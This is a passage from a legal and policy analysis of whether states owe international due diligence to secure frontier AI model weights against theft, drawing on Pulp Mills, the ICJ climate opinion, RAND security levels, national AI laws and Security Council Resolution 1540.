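If the no-harm rule covers weights, the two governments could divide the work of protecting them. State A would rely on its jurisdiction over the company for all of its part, and State B would rely on its jurisdiction over its own territory.

| Task | What State A should require | What State B should require | Why the work divides this way |
|---|---|---|---|
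| Vet staff | The company screens everyone who can reach the weights from its offices or remotely | The operator screens technicians, guards and maintenance workers | Each state regulates the employer and holds the records of people living there |
| Guard the site | The company uses only sites that meet a set security level | The operator controls entry, passes inspections and can call the police | State A can restrict the export; only State B can enter without consent |
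| Manage encryption keys | The company stores keys apart from the weights and limits who can use them | The operator keeps its own staff from copying keys that reach the site | Headquarters sets the policy; the machines run in State B |
| Log access | The company records every account that opens or copies the weights | The operator records visitors and unusual network traffic | The evidence is in two places |
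| Report a breach | The company tells State A's regulator | The operator tells State B's regulator | Each state can compel reports from the business it regulates |

Neither state can leave all the protection to the other, as encryption shows. If State A's rules require the company to encrypt the stored copy and keep the keys in State A, a thief who takes a drive from the data center cannot use what is on it. But the machines in State B ordinarily have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder in the running system may still be able to copy them. State B's supervision of the site would have to prevent that.

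How the thieves got the weights often indicates which government to blame. If they used a manager's stolen password and State A had never required better protection for such accounts, State D should complain first to State A. If they bribed a technician whom nobody had vetted, it should complain first to State B. If both governments were careless and both failures contributed to the theft, State D can complain to both, and each is responsible for its own failure.

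A third state may have a duty. If the company rents space from a cloud provider headquartered in State F, State F has jurisdiction over the provider's parent, much as State A has over the developer. State F could require the provider to vet its administrators in every country where it operates, including State B.

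## How much care would a state have to take?

No treaty or judgment specifies how well the company must guard its weights. If the no-harm rule covers weights, State A and State B both owe due diligence, and a court would have to work out what that means from cases about other dangers. The most detailed guide is *Pulp Mills*, in which Argentina objected to a factory that Uruguay had allowed a company called Botnia to build on their shared river.

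### Rules, and somebody to enforce them

The pulp mill discharged its waste water into the river. Argentina argued that a 1975 treaty on the river imposed an obligation of result, so Uruguay's efforts would be no defense if the mill caused pollution. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that Uruguay owed due diligence instead. This meant adopting appropriate rules, keeping "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and supervising private operators, for example by monitoring them.

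The judges found no proof that Uruguay had failed to take the required care. Its environmental authority had required the mill to use the best available techniques, and the authority tested the river at 16 sites independently of Botnia. It began monitoring more than a year before the mill opened. On one day in January 2008, the concentration of a group of chlorinated pollutants in the waste water reached 13 milligrams per liter, above the limit of 6. The court still found no breach, because Argentina had not shown that this was more than an isolated episode.

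Uruguay did lose on procedure, because it had failed to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while planning the mill, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). A government can therefore supervise a company well and still break the law by failing to cooperate with its neighbor.

In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court described the same duty as putting in place a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. Caroline Foster, in a working paper on the opinion, calls this the classic formulation. For model weights, State A would need a security law and officials who check that the company obeys it, using some evidence they gather themselves. A regulator that relied only on the company's annual letter would be doing much less than Uruguay did.

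State A should not count on the tolerance the court showed in Pulp Mills for one day of high readings. Botnia's permit let it average its figures over a year, but a single theft can release a copy of the weights that the company can never recall. A careful government would want the weights protected by several defenses, so that no single failure would be enough to let them out.

The court also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project could do significant harm across a border. It let each state decide what the assessment should contain, but said that the state must complete it before the project begins and that continuous monitoring must follow, where necessary throughout the project's life. For model weights, the equivalent would be a study of how a thief might get a new model and what the thief could do with it, completed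 before the company moves the model into the data center. Officials would need to update the study when the model or its defenses changed.

*Pulp Mills* concerned pollution and rested on a treaty, so State A could argue that it has no bearing on software. In response, State D could cite a 2024 annex to the annual report of the UN's International Law Commission. The annex interprets the court's wording to mean that diligence is not limited to preventing environmental damage. That makes the case a reasonable guide to what diligence involves, but it doesn't prove that states have a duty of diligence to protect model weights.

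### Why the standard moves

In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held states to a "stringent" standard of diligence because the danger was grave, urgent and scientifically established beyond dispute. State D can't simply claim the same standard for weights, because the judges relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and there is no comparable evidence on how likely a gang is to steal a model and use it to attack a hospital.

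Two other parts of the opinion help State D more. The judges said that a state must do more as the possible harm becomes more probable or more serious. They also agreed with an earlier ruling that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, so State A could not wait for certainty before acting.

The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) also lists the probability and degree of risk first among its factors. The others are scientific and technological knowledge, the available technologies, international rules and standards, and each state's capabilities and resources. The Institute is an association of scholars, and its resolution covers only the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. A court could apply the resolution to model weights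 only by analogy, though the judges in the climate opinion used nearly the same factors.

A state that learns more about a risk can be held to a higher standard of care, even if nothing else changes, and it can't avoid this by staying ignorant. The court expects governments to actively seek the information they need to judge a risk, if they have the means. If State A has a frontier developer and never asks what its models can do, it will struggle to argue later that it didn't know about the danger.

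States must also use technology that is readily available, although the court accepted that cost matters, especially for a state with fewer resources. If a cheap hardware limit on outgoing data would have stopped the theft, State B would have to explain why it had not required one. It could reply that RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work.

Capability is the factor most likely to make the two governments' duties differ. The court, like the seabed chamber, accepted that more capable states may have to do more, but it gave poorer states no general exemption. State B might send two inspectors where State A would send twenty, but it would have to send some.

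Because these factors change, a government needs to review the security level it sets regularly. Precautions that were adequate when models could write only simple scripts may be inadequate once a model can carry out a whole attack. Equipment that no company could buy in 2024 may be ordinary by 2028. A court should judge State A by what it could have known and done before the theft, because in hindsight any theft can look like the result of negligence.

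A state can meet this duty even if a theft succeeds. The court repeated its view from *Bosnia v. Serbia* that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm as far as possible. A government can pass laws, inspect companies and issue warnings, but it cannot control how clever or lucky a thief is. If it had to guarantee that no theft occurred, it could be sure of complying only by forbidding companies to hold dangerous weights, and the no-harm rule does not require a state to ban a lawful business.

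### A published list of controls

Fairly specific measures are now available to prevent theft by criminals and insiders. In August 2026, RAND proposed 262 controls for SL3, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a company could phase them in within six to twelve months.

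Suppose criminals steal the weights and State A argues that nobody knew what security to require of an AI company. That argument would have been weak even before August 2026, because NIST had maintained its general catalogue of security controls for years, and RAND had warned in a 2024 report that adequate security would need investment, "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make.

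For a theft after August 2026, whether State A can plead lack of time depends on the date. RAND published the controls on August 25, 2026, so a company that began at once would finish between late February and late August 2027. If the theft happened in October 2026, State A could fairly say that the company had not had time to introduce all 262 controls. It would still have to show that work had begun, since the company could have introduced the most urgent controls first. State A could not use lack of time as an excuse for a theft in October 2027.

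State A would do better to question the list's authority. RAND started the project on its own initiative, and its report is not legally binding. The report's timetable is an estimate, and State A could bring evidence that companies needed longer. A missing control would also prove little if it had nothing to do with how the thieves got in. Still, State A could no longer claim that the measures were unknown, and it would have to explain why specialists were wrong to think them feasible.

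### How far companies have got

Public estimates of developers' security are informal, and some are probably out of date. An undated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most AI companies at SL2 to SL3 and suggests that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk gives a similar estimate of companies' current level. In a report on protecting research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights, RAND notes that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" practices close to those it recommends at the lower levels.

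State A can order the company to show the regulator what it has done to protect the weights, so the government does not have to rely on guesses like these. If State A never asked, that would itself be evidence of poor diligence.

SL5 looks more attainable than it did in 2024, at least for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company could already build SL5 sites for this purpose with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and includes data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. However, operating limits restrict such a site's general use, and it would not protect other copies of the weights that researchers kept somewhere more convenient.

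The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the data centers that companies use for frontier development. The June 2026 version has 43 controls and a target of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on facilities, hardware and staff because a developer has to plan these years ahead.

Given these lead times, State A can't reasonably demand SL5 from every developer this year, but it can refuse to approve a new data center that could never meet SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort by the United States and argues that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. In the running example, the company loses part of its investment when thieves copy the model, but it doesn't bear the full harm of the deaths in State D.

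There is less evidence about SL4, so its feasibility can only be inferred. If a company can reach SL3 within a year, and proven technology can support an SL5 site for limited purposes, then a developer willing to work more slowly can presumably reach SL4.

### Matching the security to the model

No court has paired models with security levels. The table illustrates how a diligent government might do it, and another could reasonably choose differently.

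| What the model can do | Security the state would demand | Oversight the state would exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Little that models already free to download cannot do | SL2 | The company registers the model and reports breaches; officials make occasional spot checks |
| Complete long cyberattacks in some attempts, beyond what free models can do | SL3, within a fixed period | Yearly inspections and an independent audit; access to logs; power to fine the company or restrict access to the weights |
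| Give substantial help in killing large numbers of people or disabling essential services in several countries | SL4, with a dated plan for SL5; SL5 now for any copy that can run at a specialized site | Permanent inspectors; vetting of staff; approval before the company moves a copy; warnings from counterintelligence; power to halt work |

The model in the running example belongs at least in the middle row. SL3 would probably keep out a criminal gang but not State C's intelligence service. A government that settled for SL3 would be accepting that risk on behalf of foreigners and should be able to explain why SL4 was not worth the cost.

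If a model could help kill thousands of people, even a small chance of theft is serious and justifies SL4 and much closer supervision. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, to see how the US government and AI developers could strengthen security. The nuclear comparison is most useful for the most dangerous models, since few people would let a nuclear operator certify its own security.

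Deciding which row a model belongs in is difficult, and a developer has a commercial reason to prefer a less demanding row. State A could run its own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, or require independent ones. It would also have to repeat the tests as attack techniques and free models improved.

### A law that nobody enforces

Suppose State A passes a law requiring SL3 but hires no inspectors. Each year the company certifies that it complies, and the regulator files the certification without checking it. But dozens of contractors share a password that gives access to the weights, and criminals buy the password from one of them.

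If State A owed a duty over the weights, it has probably breached that duty. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said that a state would be responsible if it failed to take all appropriate measures to enforce its rules on an operator. State A's law is also evidence against it, because it shows that the government knew about the danger and considered SL3 reasonable. The court used Uruguay's law in a similar way when it measured the mill against Uruguay's own phosphorus limits, because the river commission had set none.

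State A would not have been safer with no law at all, because diligence requires rules as well as enforcement. It might have been safer with a weak law, however. Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, thought the ruling most clearly showed that the rules against pollution on the river were weak. If a court looked only at State A's own law, State A would benefit from requiring little, so State D should also cite outside standards.

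State A could say that the law was new and that security experts were hard to hire. That would be a reasonable excuse for some months, but not for several years. The court expected monitoring to continue after a project starts, and a regulator that never visits the company or checks its access logs is not monitoring it.

### A good defense that fails

In another version, State A requires SL3, inspects the company twice a year and makes it fix any problems the inspectors find. A criminal gang steals the weights even though all 262 controls are in place.

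RAND's definition allows for this, since an SL3 system will only "likely" stop such a gang. If the company's defenses stop 95 percent of serious attempts and it faces 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a theft alone is weak evidence of how careful the company or the government was.

State A would normally not be in breach. State D could still win if it showed that SL3 was too low for this model. For example, State A might have chosen SL3 when the company's best model was mediocre at hacking, and kept it after tests showed that a new model could take over hospital networks. The company's compliance would then be no defense, because State D's complaint would be that State A had required too little security.

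### Without an agreed benchmark

In either case, State A could argue in its defense that there is no agreed benchmark. No treaty sets a security level for weights, and the SL scale comes from an American research organization that did not intend it as a compliance standard. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, the river treaty required both countries to follow the recommendations of international technical bodies where relevant, and both accepted a European Commission document as the industry standard for pulp mills. State A has accepted no similar standard for weights.

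The International Court of Justice, however, did not require that much agreement. It used the European document to decide whether the mill's technology was good enough, even though neither Argentina nor Uruguay belongs to the European Union. In its climate opinion, the court went further and said that current standards may come from non-binding norms, including recommended technical norms and practices.

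State D could therefore cite NIST's catalogue and RAND's controls as evidence of what reasonable care involves, without claiming that either binds State A. It could also cite the practices of other leading developers and the rules State A imposes on contractors that hold its secrets. If State A demands better security for its tax records than for a model that can disable hospitals, it would have to explain why.

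Relying on common practice is risky for State D, because the whole industry may be lax. The European document in *Pulp Mills* described the best available techniques rather than average practice, and State D should ask the court to judge AI security by the same standard. State A would object that State D was trying to bind it to rules it had never accepted. The judges in *Pulp Mills* refused to apply a European treaty on impact assessment for a similar reason, because Argentina and Uruguay had never joined it.

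A court could still decide the clear cases. If State A let a developer use SL1 defenses for a model capable of attacking hospitals, hardly any expert would call them adequate, and the judges would not have to choose a scale. If the dispute were about whether State A should have required SL4 instead of SL3 in a particular month, the experts would probably disagree, and the court would probably give State A the benefit of the doubt.

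## What do national laws now require of AI developers?

If State D accused State A of tolerating weak security, a court would probably start with State A's own law, as the International Court of Justice did with Uruguay's law in *Pulp Mills*. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mention the security of frontier models or their weights. The US federal government has no such statute, although many leading developers are American. China, South Korea and the United Kingdom have broader rules that may protect weights without mentioning them.

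### The security duties compared

| Law | Who must comply | Security duty | Unreleased models | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) on the EU market, wherever the provider is based | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Included if bound for the EU market; doubtful if the company only uses the model internally | The European Commission, which can demand documents and access to the model |
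| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework covering "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Included | No inspectors |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, described "in detail" | Included | No routine inspectors; a new state office reviews incident reports |
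| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | The same as California | Included | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of AI systems above 10²⁶ training operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Unclear | The science ministry |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Everyone who operates a network | Prevent the leak or theft of network data | Probably included, as data on the company's network | Police and internet regulators |
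| UK, Network and Information Systems Regulations | Larger cloud providers and operators of essential services | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures against security risks | Only on the systems of a provider that must comply | The Information Commissioner, for cloud providers |

None of these laws names a security level, so a lawyer can't tell from their text whether a company at SL2 is breaking the law.

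### Europe's standard

A developer that carelessly left frontier weights on a badly configured server would break the European rule, because its protection would be inadequate whatever it had promised its customers. The AI Act does not define "adequate", but companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the Code requires extensive cybersecurity measures.

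The Code's security chapter requires a company to set a goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to SL3. It must also include any other attackers the company expects, and a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect foreign intelligence services. The company must also encrypt the weights, guard against insiders, and keep a register of every device that holds the weights, which addresses RAND's worry about forgotten copies.

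The Code exempts any model less capable than one anybody can already download, and the duty to protect a model's weights ends when the company publishes or securely deletes them. Protection is therefore strong for frontier models and weaker for less capable ones, much as the International Law Commission's reasoning about changing risks would suggest.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the duty under the Act and show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

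The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they put their models on the EU market. A non-EU State A would have a weak defense if it argued that its company already answers to the European Commission, because the Commission's officials can't enter a data center in State A without permission, and State A itself owes the duty to State D. France could make a better argument about a French developer, since EU law is part of the law that France applies.

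### Three American states and the promises companies write

California's law differs by holding large developers to their own written commitments. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is securing unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A developer that promised SL4 and delivered SL3 would therefore break the law, even though one that promised and delivered only SL2 would comply.

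This gives a company a reason to promise little. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so a regulator could ask what it did about NIST's catalogue or RAND's list of controls. But the company could answer that it had considered them and chosen weaker measures.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's RAISE Act because the bill, as the legislature passed it, required companies to have reasonable protections. The version the governor first signed still required a developer's safety protocol to include "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

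The governor had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a framework duty like California's. New York therefore dropped a standard close to the European one before it took effect.

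In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt this model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the Illinois law as requiring safeguards against the theft of weights from January 1, 2027. The law takes effect on that date, but in the text the state senate passed, the framework duty starts a year later. Nee is right that a company will have to adopt safeguards, since it must implement whatever safeguards it describes, but the law doesn't set a minimum.

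The word "unreleased" is also open to two readings. It could mean weights the company has not published, which would include those behind a chatbot used by millions of people. It could also mean the weights of a model the company has not yet launched, in which case the duty would end at launch, even though the weights were still secret and worth stealing. The statutes define "deploy" but not "release". They also require companies to publish each model's "release date", which supports the narrower reading. The broader reading makes more sense, because a chatbot's developer has as much reason to protect its weights after launch as before.

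### Would the state laws cover the hospital attack?

California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "storage" of a model, so their legislators recognized that a model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims don't have to be in the United States, so State D's patients would count toward the 50.

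The attack itself fits the definition poorly, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang chose the hospitals and supervised the stolen model during the break-in, that provision would not cover the attack, no matter how many patients died. Another provision covers a model that evades its developer's control, but that does not describe a model copied by thieves.

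The framework must still cover the security of model weights, because the laws list it as a separate requirement. But the laws define the whole framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that it had designed its security around those risks, and that human criminals using a stolen model were not among them.

The revenue threshold leaves out some developers too. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales could train a frontier model without being subject to the framework duty. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law. The framework duties also bind developers, not data center owners, so a government in State B's position would gain little from copying them.

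### Fines and inspectors

The second part of diligence is enforcement. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company large enough for the framework duty to apply. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

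The EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, so there is hardly any enforcement record yet. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the technical expertise to oversee AI agents, and inspecting a developer's defenses would require similar expertise.

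Both American laws were originally stricter. A California Legislature analysis records that lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives that law's original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. New York's original version also treated unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident in itself. The corresponding provisions in all three states now require companies to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured.

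Illinois has the best answer to the lack of inspectors because it requires annual independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), this requirement distinguishes its law from those of California and New York. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result.

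However, the auditor checks whether the company followed the law, and the law mostly requires the company to follow its own framework. The state then receives a redacted copy of the report, and the company may redact material to protect its cybersecurity, among other reasons. It would probably most want to redact the pages about weights. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay's officials took their own samples from the river, whereas an Illinois official might never see the equivalent results for model weights.

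If State A had copied California's law, it could show a court that it had a rule but would struggle to show that anyone enforced it. Copying the Illinois law would help it show enforcement, but the rule would be no better. The European model has a real standard and a regulator that can apply it, so it comes closest to satisfying both parts of diligence, provided the Commission uses its powers.

State D could also quote the legislatures' findings as evidence that the government knew about the danger. The California and New York findings warn that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution".

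### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to protect their networks and prevent the theft of data. Model weights are data, so a Chinese developer that stored them carelessly could break this law even though it was not written for AI. Since January 2026, the most serious violations can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Chinese authorities also have broad powers to enter and inspect premises, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often they use them to check on weights.

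South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of very large AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. A regulator could read this to include theft. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Even a lenient court would not consider a fine of that size much of a deterrent for a frontier developer.

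The UK has no statute on frontier AI. Its network security regulations apply to cloud providers, with fines of up to £17 million, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend them to large data centers. This approach suits a state that hosts data centers, because it regulates the site regardless of who owns the model. It might not cover a developer that keeps weights on its own office servers.

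### What Washington did in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the order creates a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency designate the most capable as "covered frontier models". It also bars reading any of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing. Developers are to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order calls this arrangement a "voluntary framework", as quoted in R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

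Early access lets officials learn what a model can do. That would help the government choose a security level, but it does not require a company to meet one. Early access also makes it harder for the government to claim that it did not know what the model could do.

A national security memorandum of June 5 comes closer to preventing theft. According to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), it gave federal agencies 120 days, ending on October 3, to build partnerships with companies on sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and securing data centers. Hersman criticizes the guidance for treating the partnerships as ad hoc arrangements and wants a permanent center where officials and companies can share classified information.

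On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the government forced Anthropic to take down two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and a safeguarded version called Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the action and described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the models were offline worldwide for 18 days.

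The legal instrument was an export directive on foreign nationals' access to the models, according to Mondaq. It controlled who could use the models through Anthropic's service but did not require stronger security for the weights. Commerce Department officials later lifted the directive, although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users.

Still, the episode would weaken State A's case if it told State D that it had no power over its AI companies. If State A could shut down a product within days because foreigners might misuse it, it could presumably have ordered the same company to encrypt its model weights. State A might answer that an emergency power over exports is different from permanent supervision of security. That would be a fair point about American law, but less persuasive as an account of what State A was able to do.

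On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it. The seabed chamber refused to accept a contract between a government and a mining company as a substitute for legislation, and a company can leave a voluntary accord more easily than a contract.

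Some commentators think the administration controls more than its documents show. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls the framework that followed the June order a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Secrecy may be sensible for a test of a model's hacking ability, but State D could not judge from abroad whether unpublished rules were adequate, and State A would have to produce them in court if it wanted them counted in its favor.

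### What Congress has not passed

As of December 1, 2026, Congress had passed no statute that governs the security of frontier weights or overrides the three states' laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an earlier Trump executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require audits, license independent organizations to assess companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic sponsor, Lori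 Trahan, was rewriting it in November to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Senators have discussed imposing a duty of care on AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. The plan would restore roughly what New York removed. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that it would also block some state laws, and that Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Democrats won both chambers in November, but to override a veto, their 56 senators and about 259 representatives would need at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate and around 30 in the House.

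Senator Maria Cantwell's October 7 proposal would have NIST write risk-based standards and require audits before a developer releases a dangerous model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. These audits would come late for weight security, because theft is most dangerous in the months before release.

Preemption matters to State D because the Articles on State Responsibility attribute the conduct of a territorial unit's organs, such as California's legislature, to the country as a whole. The federal government can therefore count state laws as part of its own diligence. If Congress overrode those laws without replacing them, the United States would have less evidence of diligence to show a court.

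Two proposals from outside Congress deal directly with theft. The first, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), argues that the federal government should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. It is addressed to the president, who could act while Congress was still negotiating.

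*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, goes further and proposes a federal scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. Agencies would publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models, and would test, among other things, whether the safeguards protect a model from theft. The paper compares these examiners to those who oversee banks and nuclear plants.

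This is the only American proposal here that expressly combines a required level of protection with officials who would check for theft. It would satisfy both parts of diligence if Congress funded enough examiners and they could order a company to fix the problems they found. But it is still only a proposal, and its stated purpose is to protect Americans. State D could cite it to show that such supervision was practical, but not that the United States thought it owed this to foreigners.

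### When the constitution gets in the way

State A might say that its constitution stopped it from regulating its developers. In the United States, the most likely obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

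In the 1990s, the US government required a license to export encryption software, including by publishing it online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. This reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer meant, although researchers do publish weights so that others can study them.

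Even if weights are speech, the free speech objection applies mainly to rules against publishing them. A company that must encrypt its private copies and screen its staff can still publish whatever it likes. California's requirement to publish a security framework may raise a more serious free speech problem than a duty to secure the weights, because it compels the company to speak.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, stated in its 1932 opinion on Polish nationals in Danzig that a state can't rely on its own constitution to escape its international obligations. Article 3 of the Articles on State Responsibility likewise makes international law the only basis for judging whether an act is internationally wrongful.

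In the closest precedent, the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, a tribunal in Geneva held that inadequate legal powers could not excuse Britain's failure of due diligence. A private British shipyard had built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The American minister in London warned the British government, but the ship escaped in July 1862 and captured or destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. Britain argued that it had done what its domestic law allowed, but the tribunal ordered it to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships.

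The case is a strong comparison for State D because Britain lost for letting a dangerous private product leave its territory. But the two governments had agreed by treaty on the duty of diligence before the tribunal met, and Britain had been warned about a specific ship. The case therefore helps State D answer the excuse about domestic law, but does not prove the duty itself.

State A would do better to base its free speech argument on international law. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ accepted that a state trying to prevent harm may act only within the limits of international law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression, though it permits restrictions that are necessary for national security or public order. State A could use this argument against a demand to ban open-weight models, but the argument would help little if State D had only asked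 for encryption and physical security.

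## Could the Security Council or a treaty oblige every state to secure weights?

State D's claims so far rest on customary rules that State A and State B can dispute, or on national laws that many countries don't have. The UN Security Council could settle whether a duty exists, because the UN Charter obliges all 193 member states to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council used that power to require every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It could pass a similar resolution on model weights. States could also agree a treaty, but it would bind only those that joined.

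### What Resolution 1540 requires

In 2003, US President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that he wanted the Security Council to criminalize the spread of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 on April 28, 2004. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that existing law was not enough because the weapons treaties had different members and provisions, and because private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying weapons-related goods and know-how. The second problem is greater for frontier AI, since private companies make and keep the dangerous item itself, the model weights.

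The full text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Paragraphs that begin with "Decides" bind every state, while those that begin with "Calls upon" are only requests.

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to obtain, make, move or use the weapons. Paragraph 2 requires each state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from doing these things, and from attempting, assisting or financing them.

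Paragraph 3 is the closest model for a duty to guard weights. It requires domestic controls over the weapons and "related materials". A state must account for these items, protect them physically, and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. It must police its borders against smugglers and brokers. It must also control exports and the financing and transport that support them, check who the end users are, and punish violations.

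In paragraph 4, the Council set up a committee of all its members and asked each state to report to the committee within six months. Paragraph 5 preserves existing rights and duties under the main weapons treaties. In the remaining paragraphs, which are softer, the Council encouraged national control lists, invited states to help those that lack the means, asked governments to inform industry of its obligations, and called for cooperation against trafficking. It also reserved the right to take further decisions.

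The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures but sets no specific standard for locks or inspections, so each state decides what is enough for its own facilities. Under a resolution on weights with the same wording, State D could still argue about SL3 and SL4, but State B could no longer claim that it had no duty.

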